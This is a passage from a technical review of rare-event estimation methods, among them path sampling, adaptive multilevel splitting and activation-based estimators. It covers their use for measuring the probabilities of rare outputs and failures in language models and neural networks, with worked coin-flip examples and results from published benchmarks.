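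Their second test addresses part of that problem. They repeated the calculation with only the first half of the moves at each tilt and compared the two histograms. Most bins changed little, but in some tail bins the change was almost as large as the final estimate. They warn that longer runs may still shift these values substantially, but they think the order of magnitude is likely right. A change of that size means the half-length estimate was either close to zero or about twice the final one. If it was close to zero, the chains had only just reached that part of the tail, and the order of magnitude is less certain than the authors suggest. They conclude that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

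The completions show why some chains moved slowly. Many completions with extreme readability scores contain no difficult prose. In one, the rhinoceros's friend has a name that soon turns into the syllable "ru" repeated more than fifty times. The readability index rises by 4.71 for every extra character in the average word length, so one enormous word can produce an extreme score. The model also gives such text a fairly high probability, because after many repetitions of "ru" the most likely continuation is another "ru".

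This makes it hard for the chain to escape repetition. Regenerating from a cut inside the long word usually produces more of the same, while regenerating from a cut before it usually produces an ordinary sentence, which the algorithm rejects. Dorman and colleagues report that strongly tilted chains often got stuck in these states. Counting consecutive repeated tokens takes little compute and could help filter out unreadable text before it is complete.

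Results were similar but less uniform when the researchers reused the same tilts on four more prompts with half as many moves. The pooled estimate nearly always reached further into the tails than direct sampling did, but not for the low-readability tail of one prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompt needed different tilts.

### A test on events with known probabilities

A stricter test requires rare events whose probabilities are known in advance. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, as a comparison for their own estimator. Each event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a ten-token output.

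Such events have accurate reference values because the model outputs the probability of every possible next token. For each ordinary completion, we add up the target token's probability at every position until it first appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so we can estimate that probability by averaging over many completions. The estimate is accurate even if the token never appears, since every completion contributes a small positive amount. Yang and colleagues used about a million completions and got relative errors of around 1% even for the rarest single-token events they list.

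They then used path sampling with a record of whether the token appeared and a score to guide the chains. The score was the logarithm of the token's next-step probability, averaged over the ten positions. They ran ten chains through tilts from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 1,219 moves per chain at each tilt. They also drew 6,090 direct samples, for a total of 128,000 completions per event.

| Target token | Reference probability | Hits expected in 128,000 ordinary completions | Hit rate in the test, relative to the reference | Estimate from path sampling |
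|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 0.00062 | 79 | 1.7 times | 0.00060 |
| atten | 0.000011 | 1.5 | 5.8 times | 0.0000074 |
| iminary | 0.0000018 | 0.2 | no hits | 0 |
| sembly | 0.00000012 | 0.02 | no hits | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 0.000000014 | 0.002 | no hits | 0 |

Path sampling was accurate for the most common token and about 35% too low for the second most common. For the three tokens with probabilities below about 0.00001, its estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the local nature of shooting moves, which they say makes isolated groups of successful texts hard to find.

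The test was fair in several respects. The reference values clearly show that the zeros are wrong. The guiding score was closely related to the event, and Yang and colleagues used the same score to train their own estimator. They followed the published procedure for burn-in, convergence checks and pooling. By their accounting, path sampling used 1.38 times as much compute as one estimate with their method, including the training that their method requires. Ten-token outputs should also have suited path sampling, because a cut near the beginning discards little text.

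But the budget was small, at about one sixtieth of the completions that Dorman and colleagues generated for each score. The limit of about 0.00001 is also close to what 128,000 ordinary completions can detect, because the chains made the event at most about six times as frequent in the cases in the table where the increase can be measured. With the same increase, the expected number of hits for "iminary" would have been between one and two, so finding none would not have been surprising. The expected number for "sembly" would have been about 0.09.

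A larger budget alone would not have solved the problem. A sixfold increase, to eight million completions, would have produced on average five or six hits for "sembly" and fewer than one for "soDeliveryDate". The chains needed a much stronger bias towards the event.

The guiding score was probably too weak for this at the tilts used. For example, a model would normally write "iminary" only to finish the word "preliminary". If writing the first part of the word raises the token's probability at the next position from one in a billion to one half, the logarithm at that position rises by 20, and the average over ten positions rises by 2. Even the strongest tilt in the test then favours such a text by a factor of only e² ≈ 7. Before the first part of the word appears, the score may hardly change, so the chain has to reach that part by chance.

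Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for all five events, without adjusting them. Dorman and colleagues say that choosing suitable tilts is essential and usually takes experiments on each problem. Their own rule of thumb would not have helped, though. For scores whose extremes are around 10 in size, as these were, they recommend tilts up to about 0.1, which are even weaker than the ones Yang and colleagues used. A user without a reference value would have had little reason to try other tilts.

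The chains' convergence checks didn't reveal the problem either. As Yang and colleagues note, chains can satisfy the Gelman–Rubin criterion without ever finding the event. The criterion tests whether the chains have similar score distributions, which they can have even when they all stay in a region that contains no successes. Resampling the chains doesn't help, because if they all returned zero, the resulting interval runs from zero to zero.

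The test therefore shows that path sampling with general-purpose settings can fail without warning, even with a sensible-looking score. Weak tilts and isolated routes would both have produced zeros, and the test did not separate them, so it does not establish 0.00001 as a limit of the method. The result is also consistent with the 10⁻¹⁴ of Dorman and colleagues. Their event was an extreme value of the same score that guided the chains, so every small increase led towards it. In this test the event was sudden, and the score rose mainly in the last step before it.

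### Smoother scores and better moves

Stronger tilts are the obvious thing to try on the token events, but they also make chains more likely to get stuck. A different score could help more. The current score averages logarithms over ten positions, so a single promising position raises it by only 2. The logarithm of the token's total chance over all ten positions would rise by almost 20. The sum that produced the reference values could also replace the record of hits when the samples are pooled, which would give a positive estimate even from chains that never found the token. Yang and colleagues deliberately withheld this sum from all the methods they compared, because most failures of practical interest have no such formula.

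For those failures, Dorman and colleagues recommend guiding the chains with a substitute score instead of a bare label of "safe" or "unsafe". The score could be a count of words that often accompany unsafe text, or a grade that a trained model gives each completion. The probability still refers to the original label. But the token test shows that a related score is not always enough. The score has to rise over many small steps on the way to the event, and such a score may be hard to find for something as abrupt as a single wrong command.

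Better moves can help when chains are stuck. In parallel tempering, chains at different tilts run side by side and occasionally swap their current trajectories. A swap between chains i and j succeeds with probability

min(1, e^((sᵢ − sⱼ)[φ(xⱼ) − φ(xᵢ)]))

For example, suppose a chain aimed at a 90% chance of heads holds a sequence with 18 heads, and another aimed at 80% holds one with 17. They swap sequences with probability 4/9. Through such swaps, a trajectory stuck at a strong tilt can move to a weak one, change almost completely, and return by another route. Dorman and colleagues proposed swapping for their repetitive texts but did not test it.

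They also suggest using infilling models, which write a missing passage to fit the text on both sides. Such a model could change the opening of a completion while keeping the ending that gives it a high score, which shooting moves cannot do.

Another possibility is to generate the new ending with a different model R that produces high scores more often. The base probabilities then no longer cancel, and the ratio becomes

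r = e^(s[φ(x′) − φ(x)]) × [P(y′ | k)/R(y′ | k)] × [R(y | k)/P(y | k)]

For the coin at s = ln 9, redrawing with the 0.9 coin makes r exactly 1, so the algorithm accepts every move and a complete redraw gives an independent sample. For text, R could be the same model with an altered prompt, a smaller model, or a version fine-tuned to produce high scores. The target model then only needs to compute the probability of each proposed ending, which takes one pass through the text instead of one pass per token.

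If R matched the tilted distribution perfectly, a chain would be unnecessary. Dorman and colleagues note that the usual fine-tuning methods do not guarantee such a match, but that accepting and rejecting corrects for an imperfect R if the chain runs long enough. The time required depends on how severely R undersamples some of the routes to the event, because once a text that R almost never generates appears, the chain can stay on it for thousands of moves.

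## Importance splitting through intermediate levels

Importance splitting starts with many independent runs of the target system, removes those furthest from the rare event, and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. Each run is called a particle (also a walker, clone or replica). Repeated rounds of removal and copying move the particles closer to the event, and multiplying together the fractions that survive each round gives an estimate of its probability.

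The calculation uses the same levels as transition interface sampling. Let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m be score thresholds, the last of which defines the rare event. A run that passes one level has also passed all the lower ones, so

p = P(φ ≥ L₁) × P(φ ≥ L₂ | φ ≥ L₁) × … × P(φ ≥ L_m | φ ≥ L_(m−1))

With levels at 13, 15, 17 and 18 heads, the coin's factors are again 0.132, 0.157, 0.062 and 0.156. If we estimate each factor pⱼ from n independent samples, the relative variances add up:

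relative variance ≈ Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)/(n pⱼ) = 32.4/n

For a relative error of 10%, this gives the 3,240 sets per level mentioned earlier, and the total is 1/38 of what plain sampling needs. Sampling with the 0.9 coin needed only 190 sets, but choosing that coin required a formula for the tilt. Splitting leaves the probability of every step unchanged, so it needs no importance weights.

Nearly half of the variance comes from the factor of 0.062. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, point out that for a given number of levels the variance is smallest when all the factors are equal. Adding levels reduces the variance further but requires more samples. The total number of samples needed to reach a given variance is lowest when each factor is about 0.2.

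### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Placing the levels so that the factors are equal requires knowing how the scores are distributed, which is what we are trying to find out. Adaptive multilevel splitting solves this by setting each level from the particles' own scores. With N particles, of which at least k are removed per round, it works as follows:

1. Run the target system N times and score each run.
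2. Set the level at the k-th lowest score.
3. Remove every particle at or below the level. If there are K of them, multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by (N − K)/N.
4. Replace each removed particle with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
5. Change the copies at random, in a way that keeps them above the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the next level would be at or beyond the final threshold. Then multiply the estimate by the fraction of particles in the rare set.

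Suppose we start with 1,000 sets of fair flips and use the coin's four levels. About 132 sets have at least 13 heads, and we copy these until there are 1,000 again. After step 5, about 157 have at least 15 heads. The next two rounds leave about 62 and 156 sets, and multiplying the four surviving fractions gives 0.0002. With ideal copies, the relative error is 18%, compared with 111% for plain sampling with 4,000 sets.

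Step 5 is essential. The first 1,000 sets probably include none with 18 heads, and copying sets without changing them would never produce one.

### Branching trajectories and moving whole samples

The dynamic form of splitting changes a copy by keeping the parent's trajectory up to the moment it first passed the level, then rerunning the target system from there with new random numbers. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces splitting to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris, who were studying how particles pass through matter. In a shielding calculation, a simulated particle that gets deep into the shield splits into several, each with a share of the original's weight.

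Telecommunications engineers developed a similar method, RESTART ("repetitive simulation trials after reaching thresholds"), in the 1990s to study network failures. Physicists later developed forward flux sampling from transition interface sampling. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009) say in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* that they learned of RESTART only afterwards.

Forward flux sampling begins with an ordinary simulation and stores the state of the system each time it crosses the first level. It then starts many trial runs from the stored states. A trial succeeds if it reaches the next level and fails if it returns to the starting region. The end points of successful trials become the starting points for the next level. The fraction of trials that succeed at each level estimates the factor for that level, and the factors give the rate of the event as in transition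 interface sampling.

Trials run only forwards in time, so the method also works for irreversible systems. The system must be random, however, because a deterministic one would repeat the same path from each stored state. A language model that samples its tokens runs forwards and is random, but the method also needs a score for unfinished text.

The static form suits systems in which all the randomness comes at once, such as a building with random loads and material strengths, because they have no intermediate moment at which to branch. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the best-known version, subset simulation, for structural reliability in 2001. It modifies each copy with the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a small change to the random input and rejects any change that takes the score below the level. In the coin example, the proposed change could be to redo one randomly chosen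 flip.

*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) reports that adaptive levels appeared in the 2000s under three names: adaptive multilevel splitting, subset simulation and nested sampling. The static form is the one researchers have applied to neural networks, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) do in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

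The 38-fold gain depends on every copy being independent of its parent. If a copy needs ten Metropolis moves to become nearly independent, and each move requires a new run of the target system, the gain falls to about five.

### The error of the ideal algorithm

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset calculated the error assuming that every copy is an independent draw from the runs above the level and that no two particles have the same score. The calculation is simplest when the algorithm removes one particle at a time.

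We first replace each score with u = −ln P(φ ≥ score), where P(φ ≥ score) is the probability that an ordinary run scores at least as high. This keeps the particles in the same order and puts the final threshold at |ln p|. For an ordinary run, u exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Exponential distributions are memoryless, so if a run has already passed some level, its excess over that level follows the same distribution.

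At every stage, then, the N particles lie above the current level by independent exponential distances, and the lowest one is 1/N above it on average. The level rises by this gap at each removal. The number of removals J before it reaches |ln p| therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean N|ln p|. Each removal multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, which gives

p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^J

E[p̂] = exp(−N|ln p| × 1/N) = p

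Var(p̂) = p² (p^(−1/N) − 1) ≈ p² |ln p|/N

The relative error of splitting is about √(|ln p|/N). As p shrinks, this error grows only as √|ln p|, whereas the relative error of plain sampling grows as 1/√p.

For p = 0.000000001 and N = 1,000, |ln p| is 20.7 and the relative error is about 14%. The algorithm makes about 20,700 removals, so it needs about 21,700 samples, including the initial 1,000. Plain sampling would need about 48 billion runs for the same accuracy. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset also show that removing more particles per round increases the variance slightly, although its leading term stays the same for any fixed number removed.

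The approximation fails when there are too few particles. With N = 10 and the same p, the relative error is 263%. A typical run gives an estimate of about a third of p, and occasional very large estimates bring the average up to p. Averaging 100 such runs reduces the error to 26%, which is still less accurate than one run with 1,000 particles, though the 100 runs are easier to spread over many computers.

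### When the estimate is unbiased

If the levels are fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the copies hardly move. For any quantity h(x), the average over the particles multiplied by the running estimate has an expected value that starts as the true average of h. Removing the particles below a level removes the contribution of those runs from the expected value, because the running estimate falls by exactly the fraction removed. Copying random survivors leaves the expected value unchanged, and so do Metropolis moves, because they preserve the distribution of runs above the level. After the last level, the product with h = 1 is the final estimate, and its expected value is p.

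This argument does not cover adaptive levels, because they are chosen using the same particles they are then applied to. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved that the estimate remains unbiased if the copies are ideal. The static form with Metropolis moves generally has some bias, which disappears as the number of moves per copy grows.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that the dynamic form gives an unbiased estimate for any score and any number of particles, provided that the algorithm handles ties correctly. A bad score can therefore increase the variance but cannot shift the long-run average. That average has to include runs in which every particle dies out, counted as zero, because leaving them out would make it too high.

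### Why the committor is the best score

When the dynamic form copies a survivor, it treats all survivors as equally promising, but their chances can differ widely. In the coin example, suppose the score is the number of heads so far. The factors are the same as before, because a set ends with at least 15 heads exactly when its running count reaches 15 at some point. But a set that gets its thirteenth head on flip 13 has a 23% chance of finishing with 18 or more, compared with 3% if the thirteenth head comes on flip 15 and zero if it comes later.

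Only 2.8% of the sets that reach 13 heads do so by flip 15. The other 97% pass the first level with no chance of success, and most of the algorithm's copies start from them. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 66,000 trials per level instead of 3,240. Most of these trials are short continuations, so splitting still needs only about a seventh as many flips as plain sampling, but it loses most of the ideal gain.

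The committor avoids this problem. Suppose a partial trajectory has committor c, and z is a higher value. If the committor changes smoothly, without jumping over values, the trajectory has to pass through z on its way to the event, and from there it succeeds with probability z. Therefore

c = P(reach z) × z, so P(reach z) = c/z

All trajectories at the same committor value have the same chance of reaching every higher value, so it does not matter which one the algorithm copies. Continuing a randomly chosen survivor is then as good as drawing a new independent run above the level, as in the ideal calculation. But Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that computing the committor is impossible in practice for high-dimensional systems.

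### Misleading scores

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues tested different scores on a simulated particle moving at random between two valleys, which were connected by an upper and a lower channel. The event occurred if the particle reached the far valley before returning to the near one. They ran the dynamic algorithm six million times with each score, using 100 particles per run. The table compares two of the scores at the lowest temperature they tabulated.

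| | Distance from the starting valley | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate over all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Runs with a zero estimate | 38% | 8% |
| Non-zero runs with successes only in the lower channel | 48% | 99% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Non-zero runs with successes only in the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

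The two averages agree to within their statistical error, as the theorem implies. But almost every run scored by horizontal position misses the upper channel, which accounts for about three quarters of the true probability. Such a run typically gives less than a third of the correct value. Fewer than one run in 2,000 succeeds only through the upper channel, and its estimate is about 2,000 times too high. Someone who made a few hundred runs would probably see only the low values and compute a confidence interval that excludes the correct value.

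Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues call this "apparent bias", a term they take from a 1998 paper by Paul Glasserman, Philip Heidelberger and others. It happens when the easiest route through the early levels is not the one that most often leads to the event. The lower channel takes over the population before the upper channel's advantage appears. A good score keeps the proportions of the routes roughly constant from level to level.

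A second test supports this explanation. In a landscape with a single route, four scores gave similar errors, even for very small probabilities. With two routes, the errors were much larger for the one score that treated the routes differently, while the other three still worked well.

The better score in the table gave far more zero estimates. Many of its particles got stuck in a shallow dip in the upper channel, so whole populations died out more often. The frequency of zeros is therefore a poor guide to a score's quality.

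Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. At a still lower temperature, six million runs per score were not enough. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence if all the scores favour the same route, because the runs could then miss the other route under every score.

### Ties and coarse scores

Two particles can have the same score even if the score is continuous. In the dynamic form, a trajectory's first point above the level may also be its highest. If its copy also falls back from that point, both have the same maximum. The correct rule, as in step 3 above, is to remove all tied particles together, count them all in the factor, and copy only particles strictly above the level.

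Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues tested the effect of mishandling ties by simulating a randomly moving point that drifts away from its target and has a 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ probability of reaching it. The correct algorithm gave this value with populations of 10 to 200 particles. A version that always removed exactly one particle, even when several were tied, gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², more than 80 times too low, because each unnecessary round multiplied the estimate by another 99/100. Its 95% confidence interval was only about 10⁻¹³ wide, so the error was not visible in the spread of the results. The error shrinks with shorter time steps because ties become rarer, but text cannot be divided into steps smaller than a token.

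Coarse scores often produce ties. Among sets with at least 17 heads, 84% have exactly 17. If there are ten particles at this stage, the chance that all ten tie is 18%, and the method then discards them all and gives an estimate of zero. A score that records only success or failure gives every unsuccessful run the same value, so the method does no better than plain sampling.

In the static form, we can break ties by adding an independent random number between 0 and 1 to each set's head count and treating it as part of the random input. This does not change which sets have 18 heads, but it lets the algorithm remove particles a few at a time. The added number can't make one set with 17 heads more promising than another, so it does not help when the score lacks information.

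### Loss of diversity and slow mixing

Each round removes some families of particles and enlarges others. In one run by Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, all 20 final particles descended from just two of the original 20. In the dynamic form, descendants of the same particle share the beginning of its trajectory, so 20 successes may have only two independent beginnings. Larger populations keep more of the original families.

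A population has an advantage over a single chain when the event can be reached by separate routes. Suppose the event is at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails in a series of coin flips, and the score is the larger of the two counts. About half of the initial particles lean towards heads and about half towards tails. A path-sampling chain tends to stay on one side, whereas a large population is likely to keep both. If the population loses one side by chance, the probability estimate loses little accuracy, because both sides have the same chance of reaching each higher level, but the surviving examples show only one way of failing.

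In the static form, the Metropolis moves have to restore the diversity that copying removes, and this gets harder at higher levels. Suppose the level is 17 and a copy has exactly 17 heads. If each move redoes one random flip, the copy changes only when the move picks one of the three tails and it lands heads, which happens in 7.5% of moves. After ten moves, 46% of such copies are still identical to their parents. Swapping a random head with a random tail always changes which flips are heads and keeps the score at 17. Alternating between the two kinds of move allows both the arrangement and the number of heads to change.

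## Networks given random inputs

When a network is deterministic, all the randomness lies in its inputs, which suits the static form of splitting. Static splitting needs small Metropolis moves, which are easy to make in an image because every pixel is a number. They are difficult to make in a prompt because no token is a slight alteration of another, and most of the work on language models has to work around this.

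### Perturbed images

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses splitting to estimate the fraction of a given input region in which a network fails. This is an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in the region causes a failure. Verification is too slow for large networks, and when failures exist, it does not measure how common they are.

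For an image classifier, they took a correctly labelled image and considered all images whose pixels each differ from it by at most ε, with every such image equally likely. The network computes a number called a logit for each class and picks the class with the highest one. If c is the original class and z_j(x) is the logit of class j for image x, the score is

score(x) = max over j ≠ c of z_j(x) − z_c(x)

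The classifier's answer changes when the score reaches zero. The algorithm typically used 10,000 particles, kept the highest-scoring tenth at each level, copied them, and changed each copy through up to 2,000 random moves. If the region contains no failures, the levels could rise forever without reaching zero, so the algorithm stops and returns a failure probability of zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

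The main accuracy test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties to check can fail. Ten billion plain samples found no failure for eight of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172 and correctly returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, versus three minutes for plain sampling. The two methods also agreed on image classifiers of up to two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Splitting needed more moves per copy for images with more pixels.

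Estimating the probability of failure can reveal changes that a yes-or-no answer about whether failures exist would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against perturbations of up to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The network was already mostly robust to perturbations of that size. Training made failures rarer at 0.2, but at 0.3 they started becoming more common again after about 20 passes through the data.

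However, a tiny probability of failure offers little protection against an attacker. In this experiment, the smallest probability the method would report was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Suppose the failures fill a smaller cube inside the region, with sides 72% as long. Because a digit image has 784 pixels, that cube takes up 0.72⁷⁸⁴ of the region, or about 10⁻¹¹², so the method would return zero. An attacker who follows the network's gradients might still find the cube quickly. Webb and colleagues recommend their measure for failures that arise by chance, not for networks that face a capable adversary.

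*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopted the same measure, describing it as the probability of drawing an adversarial example from a distribution of perturbations. Webb and colleagues suggested replacing their random moves with ones guided by gradients, which Parulekar and Liu later did for language models.

### Searching for prompts that trigger a token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a similar problem for text. A small language model reads a random prompt of 21 to 34 tokens, and the event is that it outputs a particular target token. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their eight prompt distributions included hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code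 and English words in random order. In each distribution, tokens at different positions are independent.

The reference values come from running each model on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. The targets were up to 256 tokens per distribution and model, chosen from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had about 65,000 model calls. Even the most common targets would appear less than once, on average, in that many ordinary prompts. The reference values are rough for the rarest targets, since a probability of one in a billion gives only about four occurrences. Parulekar and Liu put the relative error there at 48%.

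Wu and Hilton's simpler sampler, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), tilts each position of the prompt separately:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) e^(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

Here pᵢ is the original distribution at position i, and T is a temperature that sets the strength of the tilt. The score sᵢ uses the gradient of the target's logit to estimate linearly how much the logit would rise if token xᵢ were at position i. The score is an average over prompts from the tilted distribution, which depends on the score, so the sampler starts with no tilt and updates both over 256 batches of 256 prompts. Each prompt's importance weight is the product of the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ.

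Tilting the token distribution at each position separately works poorly when tokens matter only in combination. For example, a model might produce the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical. Separate tilts can make particular tokens more common at both positions, but they cannot make the two positions match in general.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) removes this restriction by tilting whole prompts, with the target's logit M_t(x) as the score:

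q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(M_t(x)/T)

This is the tilted distribution from earlier, with s = 1/T. A Markov chain samples it by changing one token at a time. The chain picks a position at random and uses the gradient to favour replacements likely to raise the logit, and the acceptance rule corrects for this bias. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from a method that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

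The weights also require the normaliser Z, the average of e^(M_t(x)/T) over ordinary prompts. Wu and Hilton calculate it from the tilted samples with an identity:

Z = 1 / E_q[e^(−M_t(x)/T)]

The identity is exact, but estimates based on it can be inaccurate when the tilt is strong. For the coin at s = ln 9, 94% of the average on the right-hand side comes from sets with 13 heads or fewer, which the tilted chain produces only 0.24% of the time. If a short chain produces none of these sets, the estimate of Z is too high, and therefore so is the estimate of the probability. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error in their experiments came from other steps.

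### Estimating from activations

Both samplers return zero unless they find at least one prompt that triggers the target. That search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the hash behaves like a random function, so the probability of any particular output is about 1 divided by the number of possible outputs.

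Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works with activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. The last activation vector before the output determines all the logits through a single matrix multiplication. QLD records this vector for a sample of ordinary prompts and splits each vector into two parts, a and b. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every a with every b, so 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors. The estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target output. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so sorting the a's makes it possible to count them quickly without testing every pair.

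The coin shows why recombination can help. Suppose we flip n sets of 20 coins and combine the first ten flips of every set with the last ten flips of every other set, as well as its own. The relative variance is then approximately

200/n + 4,770/n²

so a relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 sets instead of 497,000. The gain is large because the two halves contribute equally to the event and really are independent. If the first half alone decided the outcome, recombining would gain nothing.

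QLD is meant to create similar conditions. It whitens the activations, transforming them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then splits them into two parts. Part a is the component along one direction, and part b is the rest. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened vector that produces the target, so that a single direction has as much influence as possible.

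However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, if prompts that push a to an extreme leave b near its average, recombination pairs extremes that never occur together, and the estimate is too high. More samples do not remove this error. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy improved with a larger budget but levelled off below that of the two samplers.

The table shows typical error factors, converted from their mean squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. A value of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low. Gaussian logit difference is a simple baseline that fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

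| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

ITGIS loses accuracy as models get deeper, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens that a linear estimate does not capture. Accuracy also varies widely between input distributions, which the averages do not show. In the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 on prompts with a fixed pattern of letters and words, but by a factor of more than 10 on strings of capitalised code tokens.

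These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. They fitted a curve from the raw estimates to the reference probabilities, leaving out the target being scored. The fit corrects systematic errors and turns every zero into a positive number. Nobody could make this adjustment for an event whose probability is unknown.

Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark without the adjustment, and the ranking changed. The two samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD's estimates were always positive but tended to be too high. They also tested their own method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to activations.

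In GA-AMLS, each particle is a whitened vector of 512 activations from just before the model's final normalisation step. Its score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event occurs when the score is at least zero. Computing the score takes only the normalisation and one matrix multiplication, so the sampler can move the particles many times without rerunning the whole model. Unlike tokens, activations can also change by small amounts.

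The Metropolis moves need a formula for how probable each activation vector is, and a trained model does not supply one. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a distribution π to activations from ordinary prompts. They give each whitened coordinate its own Student's t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. When they used normal distributions instead, the loss in tuning was typically about five times as high. A move from u to u′ then has the form

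u′ = u + h∇ln π(u) + √(2h) ξ

where h is the step size and ξ is random noise. The gradient is that of the fitted distribution, so it points towards typical activations and not towards the target. This helps because in 512 dimensions, a purely random step almost always leads away from the centre, to less probable vectors. Only the rising levels bring the particles closer to the event. In tuning, purely random moves typically gave twice the loss, even with twice as many steps.

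GA-AMLS had less overall bias than QLD. It also had a lower squared error on the log scale at all three model sizes, with the greatest advantage for the rarest targets. But QLD did better under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The GA-AMLS estimates were also more scattered, some far too high and others far too low, so the estimate for any single token could be badly wrong.

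Repeating the calculation does not reveal such errors, because repeated runs for the same token gave similar answers. Parulekar and Liu traced the worst underestimates, most of them on hexadecimal strings, mainly to the tails of the fitted distribution rather than to slow mixing. Small errors in the fit greatly change the calculated probability this far into the tail. A normal variable exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws, but if the fitted standard deviation is 10% too large, the calculated probability is 25 times too high. Splitting with more particles would only estimate that wrong value more precisely.

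The fitted distribution also treats coordinates as independent, just as QLD treats its two parts, but here the assumption is explicit and easier to replace. A particle may reach an activation vector that no real prompt produces, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to check against actual inputs, not as certified bounds. The method takes more computation than QLD.

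Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without sampling. They study simple layered networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It calculates how each layer changes these cumulants, and the mean at the last layer is the estimate of the average output.

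Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to a simple formula. The nonlinear step between layers is harder, so the method approximates it with a series of polynomials and drops the smallest terms. Tracking more cumulants reduces the error but requires more computation.

For a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method matches the accuracy of plain sampling about n times faster. The proof assumes polynomial nonlinearities and a small enough target error. In tests with a more common nonlinearity and 256 units per layer, the speedup sometimes exceeded a factor of 100. The advantage over sampling also grew as events became rarer. But training creates dependencies between weights that random networks lack, so these results do not show that the method would work on a trained language model.

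Both papers come from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hopes to use such estimates in training as well as testing. If an estimate changes smoothly with a model's weights, training can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Training to lower an estimate from activations could in principle reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found an example of.

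### Choosing the distribution of prompts

The benchmark's prompts are random tokens and its events are single words, which makes reference values possible but limits what can be concluded from the results. Filling in templates is one way to get more realistic prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. The title refers to an accuracy of 99.999%.

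Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models' answers varied randomly, so the researchers took a majority vote over several answers to each problem and counted a failure when the vote was wrong. Voting removes most occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

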